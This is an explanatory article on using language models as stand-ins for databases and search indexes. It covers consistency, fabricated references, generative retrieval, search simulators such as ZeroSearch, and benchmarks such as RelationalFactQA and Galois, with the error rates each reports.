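# Language models used as a knowledge base in place of a database: consistency and fabrication

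## What does it mean to use a language model in place of a database?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers train it on a very large body of writing that contains many facts, so it can answer many factual questions. People now ask models like Claude, GPT and Gemini for things they would once have looked up in a database or a search engine, such as the capital of a country, an author's works, or a table of companies with their founding years. The answer often has the same form as a database's, but the model produces it differently and may return a well-formed row that is false or describes nothing real.

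To see the difference, suppose someone wants a list of the US counties larger than 5,000 square miles, with the state and area of each.

### The request in a database

A database stores facts as records. Each record is one row of a table and describes one entity, such as a county, by attributes such as name, state and area. The schema defines the table's columns and what each may hold. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes such a table for counties in its *Gazetteer Files*, now in their 2026 edition. These are text files with a separator between fields. The Bureau defines the fields in a separate layout, and they include a state code, an identifier, and land and water area in square miles.

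In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, the request might read:

`SELECT name, state, land_area FROM counties WHERE land_area > 5000`

The database compares each county's land area with 5,000 square miles and returns the rows that pass. Excluding Alaska, 58 counties pass on the 2000 Census figures. The schema also requires the user to specify whether area includes water, which the English request leaves open. Including water raises the count to 64. One of the six added counties is Keweenaw County, Michigan, which has 541 square miles of land and over 5,400 of water. If the user adds the condition that the state be Rhode Island, the database returns a table with no rows.

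Some databases instead store facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Maricopa County, state, Arizona). A record with several columns amounts to several triples about one subject. Wikidata, the free knowledge base that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, stores facts this way.

### The same request in a language model

The text that a user sends to a model is called the prompt. Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on numbers called parameters, and large models have billions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Training never writes Maricopa County's area into a cell of its own. The facts that a model can still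 produce from its parameters, without looking anything up, are called its parametric knowledge.

Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, write the probability of a whole sequence of tokens as a product:

P(T₁, …, Tₙ) = P(T₁) × P(T₂ | T₁) × … × P(Tₙ | T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. For the county request, the model might give "San" a high probability, add it to the text, and then compute the probabilities for the next token. "Bernardino" may follow, then "California", then the digits of an area, and so on to the end of the list. Many current models first generate intermediate text, known as thinking, in which they can collect and check candidates, but they generate that text in the same way.

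At each step, the program has to pick one token using the model's probabilities. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different lists. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token. Small differences can remain even then. In *REAP*, Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026) ran a model at temperature zero, but its computations were not exactly reproducible because the hardware's eight cores added numbers in varying order. The effect on their scores was tiny.

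All this describes closed-book use, in which the model answers without search, documents or tools. Many chat products can also search for pages and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two uses. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that accuracy rose sharply at every model size when small models were given a passage containing the answer.

### What database users rely on

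A database guarantees how it handles its contents, but not that they are true or complete. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Wikidata then listed as a French citizen, leaving out his US citizenship. GPT-3, then one of the largest models, assigned a probability of 67% to France, 26% to Canada (he is not Canadian) and very little to the United States. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the differences the paper describes between databases and language models come from how each works, and most still hold for closed-book use.

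Database users expect each fact to have one stored value. Every query about the area of Maricopa County reads the same cell, and rules known as constraints can reject a second row with the same identifier. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) argues that constraints matter more now that AI agents write to databases, because the database is the last place where a rule can stop a bad write with certainty. A language model has no such cell and computes the area from the whole prompt each time, so a different prompt may produce a different area. These differences may never appear for a fact that the training text covers well, because nearly all the probability then falls on one answer, as Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) explain in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* For less familiar facts, the probability is spread over several answers, and a slight change to the prompt can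 make a different one the most likely.

A database query for counties with more than 5,000 square miles of land compares each county's area with that number. It excludes Big Horn County, Montana, which has 4,995 square miles, and includes Rosebud County, in the same state, which has 5,012. A language model generates names that are likely to follow a request for large counties, and it doesn't compare each area with 5,000 unless it writes the comparison out. One would expect this to cause the most errors for counties near the cutoff, though models have difficulty reproducing whole tables in any case. In *RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025), the best model tested reproduced only about a quarter of the expected rows.

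The query for Rhode Island returns an empty table because no row passed the filter. A language model's probabilities over its vocabulary always add up to one, so it always has some token to continue with, and it answers "there are none" only if that answer is selected over the alternatives. When Razniewski and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for the first woman on the moon, it returned Sally Ride and Eileen Collins, astronauts who never landed there. A prompt can make the empty answer more likely. Bui and colleagues had their model check whether an answer existed before giving one. For instance, the model checked whether a person had died before it named their city of death. Removing this check lowered the overall score from 0.65 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means that all answers are complete and correct.

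A value stored in a database usually has a source that a reader can check. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Land Area and Persons Per Square Mile*, the bureau calculates each area from the boundary recorded for the place in its geographic database, so someone who doubts a figure can check that boundary. A language model's closed-book answer can't be traced to a particular source in this way. For example, GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with "Warrington", although he died in Wilmslow. Razniewski and colleagues suspected that the error came from reports about a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace, but could not confirm it.

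That also makes errors hard to repair. If the bureau corrects an area, it changes one value, and every later query uses the new value. Making the same correction in a model requires further training or a direct edit of the parameters, and the side effects are hard to predict. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, a 2023 survey, lists the ease of adding, changing and deleting facts among the advantages of structured knowledge bases.

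In exchange, the user can ask a model any question in plain language, without a schema. The gazetteer files leave out population, so a user who wants it must find a second table and join the two. A user who wants to know which large counties are mostly desert may find no suitable column anywhere. With a model, the user can make either request by adding a few words to the question. Razniewski and colleagues noted that the major knowledge bases had no relation for "worked with", yet GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues. Models also have very broad coverage. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) is an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles generated from parametric knowledge alone, though its size does not show how much of the text is true.

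### Four ways for an answer to fail

A wrong value attaches a false attribute to a real entity. In an example from Satriani and colleagues, a model generated a table of counties that listed Maricopa County's area as 8,500 square miles. When asked only for that county's area, the model correctly returned 9,224. The failure was therefore one of recall (whether a particular question retrieves a fact), not encoding (whether the parameters hold it).

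A fabricated record describes something that does not exist. Alan Turing never married, and Wikidata explicitly lists "no value" for his spouse, but GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Alan Turing married" was "Sara Lavington". Researchers use the word "hallucination" for any false statement that a model presents as fact, including a wrong area or an invented wife. "Fabrication" is a narrower term that covers only inventions.

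An omission leaves out something that belongs in the answer. Gemma-3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, will most likely name all 16 German states when it can list them alphabetically. When Schrader and colleagues gave it nine states chosen at random and had it complete the list, it tended to leave out Bremen. They also looked at the probabilities behind an incomplete list of Formula 1 world champions. Some of the missing drivers had ranked high in probability during generation but never first, so they were not listed.

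Abstention means that the model declines to answer or responds that the answer is not known. This is often the right response, as with the 3,000 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote about future events and invented people. No model from before April 2024 could have learned the answers, such as how many gold medals a country won at the 2028 Olympics. Abstention counts as a failure when the model could have answered. Under the standard in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026), a model should answer if a training document directly contains the necessary information, and otherwise respond "I don't know". Few users can apply this standard because it requires access to the training data. Users can at least see an abstention, but they generally need an outside record to find the other three failures. An omission is especially easy to miss because it leaves no false statement to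 check.

### Origins of the idea

The proposal to treat language models as knowledge bases goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). They turned subject-relation-object triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had models rank some 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The test, called LAMA, counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. On 41 relations from Wikidata, Google's BERT did so 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that extracted facts from text, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%. On one-to-one relations, such as capital cities, BERT's score was 74.5%. The rankings could be very close. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, BERT ranked Rome first but gave Florence practically the same probability.

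Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might only have learned which names tend to occur together. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) collects related objections from other researchers: some answers were easy to guess from the name alone, the wording of the prompt biased the result, and paraphrases of the same question drew different answers. LAMA also allowed only single-token answers and assumed that every question had one, so it could not test how a model handles questions with no correct answer or a long list of them. Knowledge base construction challenges added both cases from 2022 on.

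Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested language models with ordinary questions instead of sentences with gaps. They introduced the term "closed-book question answering", by analogy with a student who sits an exam without notes, and trained Google's T5 models to answer trivia and web-search questions from the question alone. On the TriviaQA test set, the score rose from 29.1 for the model with 220 million parameters to 50.1 for the one with 11 billion. Further training on names and dates raised the larger model's score to 60.5, which was competitive with systems that searched a text collection. Roberts and colleagues conceded that their models gave no indication of where an answer came from and produced realistic-looking falsehoods when unsure. They also conceded that they had no way to ensure that a model had learned a particular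 fact, or to explicitly update or remove one.

By 2021 Razniewski and colleagues had concluded that language models should help to curate knowledge bases but could not broadly replace them. People used models in place of databases anyway, and researchers began to ask what a model must do to serve as one. Zheng and colleagues objected that most tests counted only correct answers, which favours a model that answers everything over one that abstains when it should. They called for tests of both factuality and consistency. Factuality, in their sense, means giving many correct and few wrong answers about what the model saw in training, and abstaining on what it did not see. Consistency means that a model's answers to questions about the same fact agree, which they wanted only when the answers are correct. They argued that a model that keeps returning the same falsehood is a worse knowledge base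 than one whose errors vary.

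## When can a prompted model stand in for a search index?

A search index matches queries to documents. The oldest kind lists, for each word, the documents that contain it. A dense index represents each document's meaning as a vector, or list of numbers, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Both kinds may rank a poor match first, but they can only return documents that are in the index.

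Researchers have used language models in place of a search index to name the relevant document, write the document, or imitate the whole search engine.

### Naming the document

In *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*, Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022) trained Google's T5 models to respond to a question with the identifier of the Wikipedia article that answers it, an approach researchers now call generative retrieval. The training mixed indexing examples, which pair the opening words of an article with its identifier, and retrieval examples, which pair a question with the right article's identifier. Without the indexing examples, the model never ranked the right article first.

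The model's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the identifiers. In the best version, Tay and colleagues sorted the articles into ten clusters by similarity, divided each large cluster into ten more, and so on. Each article's identifier recorded its path through the clusters, so similar articles shared their first digits. With 228,000 articles and 11 billion parameters, this model ranked the right article first for 40.4% of questions, compared with 23.8% when the identifiers were arbitrary numbers. A dense index built on the same T5 model reached 24.3%, and BM25, a standard word-matching method, reached 11.6%.

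A model of this kind could still write a number that belonged to no article. Tay and colleagues noted that the output could be restricted to valid identifiers, but did not restrict it. *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added the restriction and extended the method to 201 million web pages, each with a two-token identifier. At each step, the program rules out every token that does not continue a real identifier, so the model can return the wrong page but cannot return an identifier that belongs to no page.

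The company that built the system sells a search service and tested the system on its own click data. The test used navigational queries, in which the user wants one particular page, such as the puzzle page for "nyt connections". The model ranked the wanted page first for 59.6% of this traffic, and a plain table of past clicks did almost as well, at 58.9%. Where the query and page had occurred together in training, the table was right 93.4% of the time and the model 88.2%, so the model reproduced the table imperfectly. The model's advantage came from new wordings for familiar pages, for which the table could not return a result. The model ranked the right page first for 30.9% of that traffic, against 17.2% for a dense index. For pages with ten or fewer training examples, the dense index did better, at 24.3% against 14.3% for the model.

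These systems needed special training. Xu and colleagues also tested general models, which had to produce the web address from memory. On a sample of 5,000 queries, GPT-6 Astra ranked the right page first for 37.5% of the navigational traffic and Claude Opus 5.5 for 36.8%, against 59.8% for the trained retriever. Both general models named the right site a little more than half the time. Neither had a table of valid addresses, so they could produce addresses for pages that don't exist.

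### Writing the document

Generative retrieval still points to a real page, but *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022) proposed that the model write its own background document and use it to answer the question. The document can contain only what the model's parameters supply. It may still help with recall, because a passage about a subject can bring out a fact that the question alone misses.

However, a document that the model writes has no author, date or address, so it can be a step towards an answer but not a source to cite.

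### Imitating the search engine

Developers increasingly train models as search agents, which write a query, read the results and search again until they can answer. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many questions and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that earned a high reward. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) estimated that one 12-hour training run sends about 64,000 queries, which would cost $587 through a commercial service for Google results. They used a language model in place of Google during training, then connected the trained agents to Google.

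To build the simulator, the researchers first had a model answer questions with a real search engine, and saved each query with the documents it returned. They labelled a document useful if a language model judged that it contained enough information to answer its query, and noisy otherwise. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen-2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on these pairs. In the prompt, the simulator is asked to act as Google and write five documents of about 30 words each. Replacing "useful" with "noisy" in the prompt changes the quality of the results.

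The agent's training starts with mostly good results and becomes harder. At step i of m, the probability of noisy documents is

pᵢ = pₛ + (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1) × (pₑ − pₛ)

Here pₛ and pₑ are the probabilities of noise at the start and the end, and b is 4. For agents with 7 billion parameters, the probability rose from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through, the fraction in the formula equals (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or one third, so the probability is 0.25, and it triples over the second half.

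The reward measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, calculated as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. An earlier reward led agents to write very long answers that were likely to include the right words somewhere. Training skips the text of the simulated documents, so the agent learns to search and read but not to reproduce that text.

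Sun and colleagues compared simulators by training the same 3-billion-parameter agent with each one, then testing it on seven question sets with real Google results. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched a correct one.

| Simulator used in training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 29.4 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 30.5 | 33.5 | 34.5 |

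The agent trained with real Google results scored 32.8, and the untrained model scored 8.8. Agents trained with the two larger fine-tuned simulators therefore did as well as the Google-trained agent or slightly better. Their leads are under two points, and Sun and colleagues report no error margins for them. The savings are much clearer, since the largest simulator cost about $71 in computing.

The evidence for raising the difficulty gradually is weaker. An agent trained with a fixed noise probability of 0.5 scored 32.6, about two points less than one trained on the rising schedule. But the rising schedule never went above 0.25, so the comparison changed both the amount of noise and its order.

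The simulator's prompt also contains the question that the agent is trying to answer and the correct answer. Sun and colleagues included both to extend the simulator's knowledge. A simulator can therefore write a useful document without recalling the fact in it, and the published examples suggest that it may recall little. One question was who came second in the 2018 Tour de France. With Tom Dumoulin's name in its prompt, the 14-billion-parameter simulator placed him second, but it placed Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. Another question was about the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*. The simulator gave the title that was in its prompt, *The Angel of Darkness*, but dated the book to 1994, when *The Alienist* was published, instead of 1997.

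ZeroSearch shows that a model can imitate search results well enough to train an agent. It does not show that the model can supply correct facts on its own, because the prompts included the correct answer, which someone with a real question would not have.

Whether the documents are true seems to matter little for training search agents. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains them in fictional worlds. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team simulates search along with six other environments. Its simulator can withhold the answer or return partial results so the agent has to keep searching. The team reports larger gains from this than from training in real environments alone.

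The documents and the answer key need to agree, because otherwise an agent can search and read well and still be marked wrong. *SearchGym* (2026) identifies such mismatches as a source of corrupted rewards in earlier offline training, and argues that stable training requires accurate rewards.

### Searching its own parameters

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write both the search queries and the search results itself, in one continuous text, and then answer the question. It leaves the correct answer out of the prompt and rewards the model for correct final answers. In the main test, the model has only its parameters to draw on, so the scores reflect what it can recall.

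The best version, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across six question sets. The same model scored 38.6% when trained to reason without writing search results, so imitating a search seems to help recall. A ZeroSearch agent built on the same model and connected to Google scored 41.5%.

Fan and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that self-search consistently outperforms training with external search. Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts, raises self-search's average to 43.1%. Over the other five sets, self-search averages 40.9%, behind the ZeroSearch agent's 41.8%. When training began from the base model, which has not learned to follow instructions, self-search scored 34.4%, against 40.4% for an agent trained and tested with real search. Most of the questions also draw on Wikipedia, which favours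 a model answering from memory.

Fan and colleagues then replaced the invented search results with real ones, without training the models further. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 30.2% to as much as 47.9%, and two smaller models also improved. Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse, perhaps because the real results looked different from the ones it had learned to write.

A model may also hold an answer that it rarely gives. With 1,024 attempts at each Bamboogle question, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.2% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with about 35% on a single attempt. Some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses. Taking the most common answer brought only marginal gains, because wrong answers can also recur. A user who does not know the answer cannot tell which attempt is right.

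### Papers and court cases that do not exist

Someone who asks for papers on a topic, or for court cases on a point of law, wants real documents. An invented one is a failure, however convincing it is, and anyone can find that out by trying to look it up.

According to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), in 2023 Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number, in 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's.

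*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) mentions a legal brief, drafted with a model's help, that cited judicial opinions and cases that did not exist. A case citation, like a journal reference, has a fixed form that includes the names of the parties, a volume, a page and a year.

Newer studies are far larger. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prompted 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, checked 331,809 of them against bibliographic databases and the web, and found no sufficiently similar title for 50.3%. The unmatched share was 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Some runs allowed online search, so the models were not always answering from memory alone, but search had no consistent effect.

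Naser tested ten models in four academic fields and checked 69,557 references against three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models did not always do better. Haiku 4.5's share was higher than the 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, while GPT-5-mini's was far lower than the 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

Of the two models that appear in both studies, DeepSeek-V3.1 missed 14% of the time in the first and 29% in the second, while Llama 4 Maverick missed 46% and 34%. The rates evidently depend on the subject, the prompt and the matching method as well as the model. All the models in both studies have successors, so the rates may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

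Many of these misses also appear to be distorted references to real papers rather than fabrications. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a real publication, mostly by title, and required 80 for a confirmed match. Of the references that fell short, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79 and were probably real papers with distorted details. Another 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, the miss rates for the ten models fell to between 9.3% and 23.8%. A garbled reference to a real paper is like a real database record with a wrong value. A reader can often repair it by finding the paper, which isn't possible if the paper was invented.

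### Why an invented reference looks right

A reference is a short record of authors, title, journal and year. As in any record a model generates, each part only has to be probable given what came before. The names of a field's prominent authors and journals occur in thousands of training texts, so the model can easily supply ones that fit. A particular paper's title may occur only a few times. If the model cannot recall it, the most probable continuation is a string of terms common in the field's titles. The model then generates a year that is typical for such work.

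Each part can therefore be plausible, or even real, when the whole record matches nothing that exists. In a 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Xu, Qiu and colleagues found a reference to an article about watermarks that protect source code. It listed Alex Brown and James Wilson as authors, 2023 as the year and the *Journal of Software Engineering* as the place of publication, but the researchers could find no such article. No step in the generation checks the finished record against a list of papers, whereas *Octen-WebGR* enforces such a check for web pages. Models invent software packages in the same way.

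The request also affects whether a model gives references. Naser put the same questions to the ten models without asking for references, and the 3,030 answers contained no formal references. A request for ten papers calls for ten records, even if the model cannot recall that many.

### Where the substitution works

A model does best on subjects that many texts discuss. In Naser's study, 26.6% of references in language processing and AI had no confirmed match, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depressive disorder but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

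A paper's age also matters, because recent papers have had less time to enter the training text. All ten of Naser's models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. Among the references that Xu, Qiu and colleagues collected, 27.6% of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. It is therefore reasonable to ask a model for the founding papers of a popular field, but much riskier to ask for last year's work on a narrow topic.

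Even on well-covered subjects, the error rates are too high for a reference list that nobody checks. Errors matter less when no one relies on the individual documents, as in agent training. Someone new to a subject may benefit from a partly correct list if it supplies names and terms to enter into a search engine.

Otherwise, someone has to check the results. Looking up a title is quick, and Naser's software took about a second per reference. Repeating the prompt can narrow the list beforehand. References a model gave in at least two of three runs had a match 88.9% of the time, against 28.6% for those it gave only once. Asking a model to do the checking works much less well. In *GhostCite*, the 13 models judged 100 references using online search, with an average accuracy of 38%, worse than guessing.

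People often don't check references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues analysed answers from 94 researchers, of whom 41.5% admitted to copying references without checking them. Of the reviewers in that group, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly. Across 56,381 papers from leading conferences in AI and computer security, the share with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some of these errors predate the widespread use of language models. But *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) also found a steep rise in non-existent references since 2024 in four collections of papers, and most of these references had passed moderation.

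Some fabricated references now appear in Google Scholar, which lists works that other papers cite even when it has no copy of them. A reader therefore has to open the paper itself to confirm that it exists and supports the claim, because another mention of it may only repeat the fabrication. Finding important papers that the model left out requires searching a real index.

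## What happens when the model must return a table of records that meet conditions?

The answer to a database query should contain every record that meets the conditions and no others. To list from memory the US counties larger than 5,000 square miles, a model must recall each county and its area, check whether the area is large enough, and continue until it has listed every county that qualifies.

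The simplest way researchers have requested such a table from a model is to ask a plain question, such as "Which US counties are larger than 5,000 square miles?" They have also used an SQL query as the prompt. SQL names the columns and conditions exactly, but the model does not execute the query. It generates a table that is likely to follow that text, as it would for a question in English.

With decomposition, software splits the query into steps. It prompts the model for the base rows, in this case counties and their areas, and then filters them with ordinary code. The code correctly excludes an area of 4,995 when the condition is above 5,000, but it can only work with the rows and values that the model supplies.

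A long table rarely fits in one answer, so with all three methods the software usually keeps asking for more rows until the model returns no new ones. This can happen long before the table is complete.

### A database that uses a model for storage

*Querying Large Language Models with SQL* (Saeed, De Cao and Papotti, 2023) presented Galois, a prototype database system that uses a language model as its storage. The user writes ordinary SQL and defines the columns. Galois assumes that each table has a key, a column whose value identifies the row, such as a city's name. It first prompts the model for the key values. For each one, it sends a short prompt that tests a condition, such as whether the city has more than a million people, or fetches a missing value, such as the current mayor. Code converts the answers to a common format, so that "1k" becomes 1,000, and does the remaining steps, such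 as computing averages.

The researchers tried 46 queries on general topics such as world geography and airports. With GPT-3.5, Galois returned 50% of the cell values correctly, compared with 44% when they asked the model the same questions in ordinary language. Queries that only selected rows did best, at 80%. Joins, which combine two tables by matching a shared value, scored zero. In one case, the model gave Italy's country code as "IT" in one table and "ITA" in the other, so the rows didn't match. A database designer would choose one code and could have the database reject the other.

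*Logical and Physical Optimizations for SQL Query Execution over Large Language Models* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) extends Galois to decide how much of each query to leave to the model. Its example is a query for European cities with more than a million people and more than 15 private hospitals. When the prompt includes both conditions, the model returns Madrid but also Rome, which it lists with only three private hospitals, and the code has no condition left to filter Rome out. When the prompt includes only the hospital condition, the model returns Zurich and Utrecht, and the code removes both as too small, leaving no results. When the prompt includes only the population condition, the model returns Madrid, Paris and Berlin with their hospital counts, and the code keeps Madrid and Berlin.

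The last plan works best because the model is more reliable about populations than about private hospitals. Galois therefore asks the model to rate its confidence in each condition as high or low. If exactly one condition gets a high rating, Galois puts only that one in the prompt. If two or more do, it includes all the conditions, and if none does, it includes none. Code then applies any conditions left out of the prompt.

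Galois also chooses between asking for whole rows at once and asking for the keys first, followed by one prompt per key. It has the model state its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can list the keys, and calculates

confidence in the query = (confidence in the keys)ⁿ

where n is the number of columns that the query returns. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Galois asks for the keys first if the result is above 0.6. A stated confidence of 0.9 gives 0.66 for four columns but 0.59 for five, so the fifth column makes Galois switch to whole rows. On a set of geography queries, this rule picked the better method 75% of the time.

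Satriani and colleagues compared the methods on 77 queries with Llama 3.1 70B. Their score averages cell accuracy, row accuracy, and how close the table is to the right size. Plain questions scored 0.254, SQL prompts 0.481, the original Galois method 0.531 and the new version 0.622. The new version used 1.7 million tokens, compared with 19.7 million for the original, which sent a separate prompt for every cell. SQL prompts used only 0.3 million tokens and did slightly better than the new version on queries with a single numerical condition.

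A better plan cannot make up for facts the model cannot recall. On the same 13 queries, the new Galois scored 0.862 for presidents of the United States and 0.482 for presidents of Venezuela.

### How much of the table is right?

Early results on whole tables were poor. In *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2024) gave four models the descriptions and column headings of 100 Wikipedia tables and had them fill in the contents. The tables averaged 78 rows and 7 columns. The researchers scored the results with F1, which is twice the number of correct cells divided by the total number of cells in the generated and real tables combined. Both missing and wrong cells lower this score.

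GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of 19.6%, when it listed the keys first and then filled in one row at a time. It scored 53.7% on the keys but only 12.2% on the other cells, so it could often identify a row without filling in the rest correctly. A number counted as correct only if it was within 0.1% of the true value.

The largest test of this kind in the Galois line of work is RelationalFactQA, which Satriani and colleagues published in 2025. It has 696 questions on subjects such as Nobel laureates, chemical elements and airports, each with an equivalent SQL query and a checked table of answers. It excludes facts that change quickly. The tables average 5 columns and 27 rows, but a few very long ones raise the row average. Three quarters have eight rows or fewer, and the longest has 904.

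The researchers tested nine models with all three methods and scored the results in two ways. Cell-level F1 counts correct values wherever they appear in the model's table. Tuple similarity is the share of expected rows (tuples) that the model returned with every value correct. The table gives both scores for four of the models, with cell-level F1 first.

| Model | Plain question | SQL prompt | Decomposition |
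|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.654 / 0.247 | 0.388 / 0.096 | 0.693 / 0.174 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.613 / 0.225 | 0.595 / 0.185 | 0.651 / 0.228 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.609 / 0.149 | 0.620 / 0.155 | 0.677 / 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.440 / 0.076 | 0.346 / 0.042 | 0.477 / 0.090 |

GPT-4.1 had the best tuple similarity of any model, at 0.247 with plain questions. Its cell F1 on the same prompts was 0.654. An invented table of four towns shows how the two scores can be so far apart:

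| Town | Founded | Population | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Bay | 1712 | 8,400 | Senn |
| Corran | 1790 | 31,000 | Ilve (should be Orrin) |
| Dunmere | 1655 | 5,200 (should be 9,600) | Tarn |
| Eskwick | 1833 | 14,500 | Marle (should be Wend) |

Thirteen of the 16 cells are right, which gives a cell F1 of 0.81, but only the row for Alder Bay is fully correct, so tuple similarity is 0.25. Cell F1 would not change if the model had also swapped the populations of Alder Bay and Corran, because both numbers would still be in the table.

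The gap between cell accuracy and whole-row accuracy grows as tables get wider. If each cell had a 0.654 probability of being right, independently of the others, a five-column row would be entirely right with probability 0.654⁵, or about 12%. GPT-4.1's rate was roughly twice that, presumably because its errors were concentrated in certain rows and questions.

Decomposition raised cell F1 for all nine models, but it lowered GPT-4.1's tuple similarity from 0.247 to 0.174 and barely changed tuple similarity for most of the others. Writing the prompt in SQL does not reliably improve the table. On the average of the two scores, SQL prompts did worse than plain questions for seven of the nine models. In the Galois tests, SQL had done far better with Llama 3.1 70B but slightly worse with GPT-4o mini.

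The low tuple scores partly reflect differences in wording and ambiguous columns, so they do not mean that three quarters of the rows were false. Satriani and colleagues examined 100 imperfect results from GPT-4.1 and found that 43 contained correct values in a different form, such as "USA" for "United States of America", which a reader would accept. In 41, the values did not fit the intended meaning of a column, an error that a clearer heading could have prevented. For example, when asked for the origin of hydrogen, the model gave the Greek roots of the name instead of the expected value, "primordial".

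The newest of the nine models date from April 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores may well understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Why conditions make the request harder

GPT-4.1 did far better on questions without conditions, which only asked for a list. The average of its two scores on these questions was 0.845 in plain language and 0.995 with decomposition, compared with 0.390 and 0.382 on questions with a numerical condition. The size of the gap is uncertain because only ten questions had no conditions, against 148 with numerical ones, but Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 showed a gap too.

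Decomposition did not help with numerical conditions, even though the code can compare numbers perfectly, because a filter removes a qualifying row if the model has supplied the wrong number and cannot restore a row that the model never listed. Of the 100 results from GPT-4.1, 30 had missing rows. Four fifths of these involved numerical conditions, particularly "greater than" and "less than".

Leaving a condition in the prompt can also lead the model to give false values that fit it. When the researchers asked for Americans born in 1937, GPT-4.1 returned several who were born in other years and listed 1937 as the birth year for all of them. Filtering the table afterwards would not catch these errors, because every row appears to meet the condition. Asking for Americans with their birth years and selecting 1937 in code would be safer, but the model would have to produce a much longer list.

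Decomposition is more clearly useful for sorting rows or keeping only the first few. Llama 3.3's average score rose from 0.174 to 0.424 on the 17 questions that required sorting, and from 0.108 to 0.517 on the 11 that limited the number of rows. These groups are small, and GPT-4.1 did not gain on either.

### Why extra columns make it harder

A database can return an extra column without affecting the others. To test whether a model could do the same, Satriani and colleagues asked for the 23 footballers in Italy's squad at the 2016 European Championship. They first requested only surnames, then added columns such as date of birth and goals per season one at a time, up to 57. They scored only the surnames, so the correct answers stayed the same throughout. GPT-4.1's F1 was 1.0 with surnames alone and 0.516 with 53 columns.

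Column order also affected accuracy. In a table of 30 columns, surnames were most accurate when they came first and less accurate as they moved towards the middle. This is probably because a model generates each row from left to right. Values that come after the surname can depend on it, but if the surname is in the fifteenth column, the model has to generate 14 facts about a player it has not yet named.

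A similar effect appeared with US counties. The results were nearly perfect when the query requested only each county's name and state. When the query also included the area, the model returned only 51 of the 3,246 expected rows. Three of the 51 listed a county that does not exist in the given state, and 40 had the wrong area.

RelationalFactQA gives an example in which the model listed Maricopa County's area as 8,500 square miles in a table but gave the correct figure, 9,224, when asked for that area alone. The answer was less accurate in the table, but the benchmark would count both answers as correct because it accepts any number within 10% of the true one, and 8,500 is 7.8% too low.

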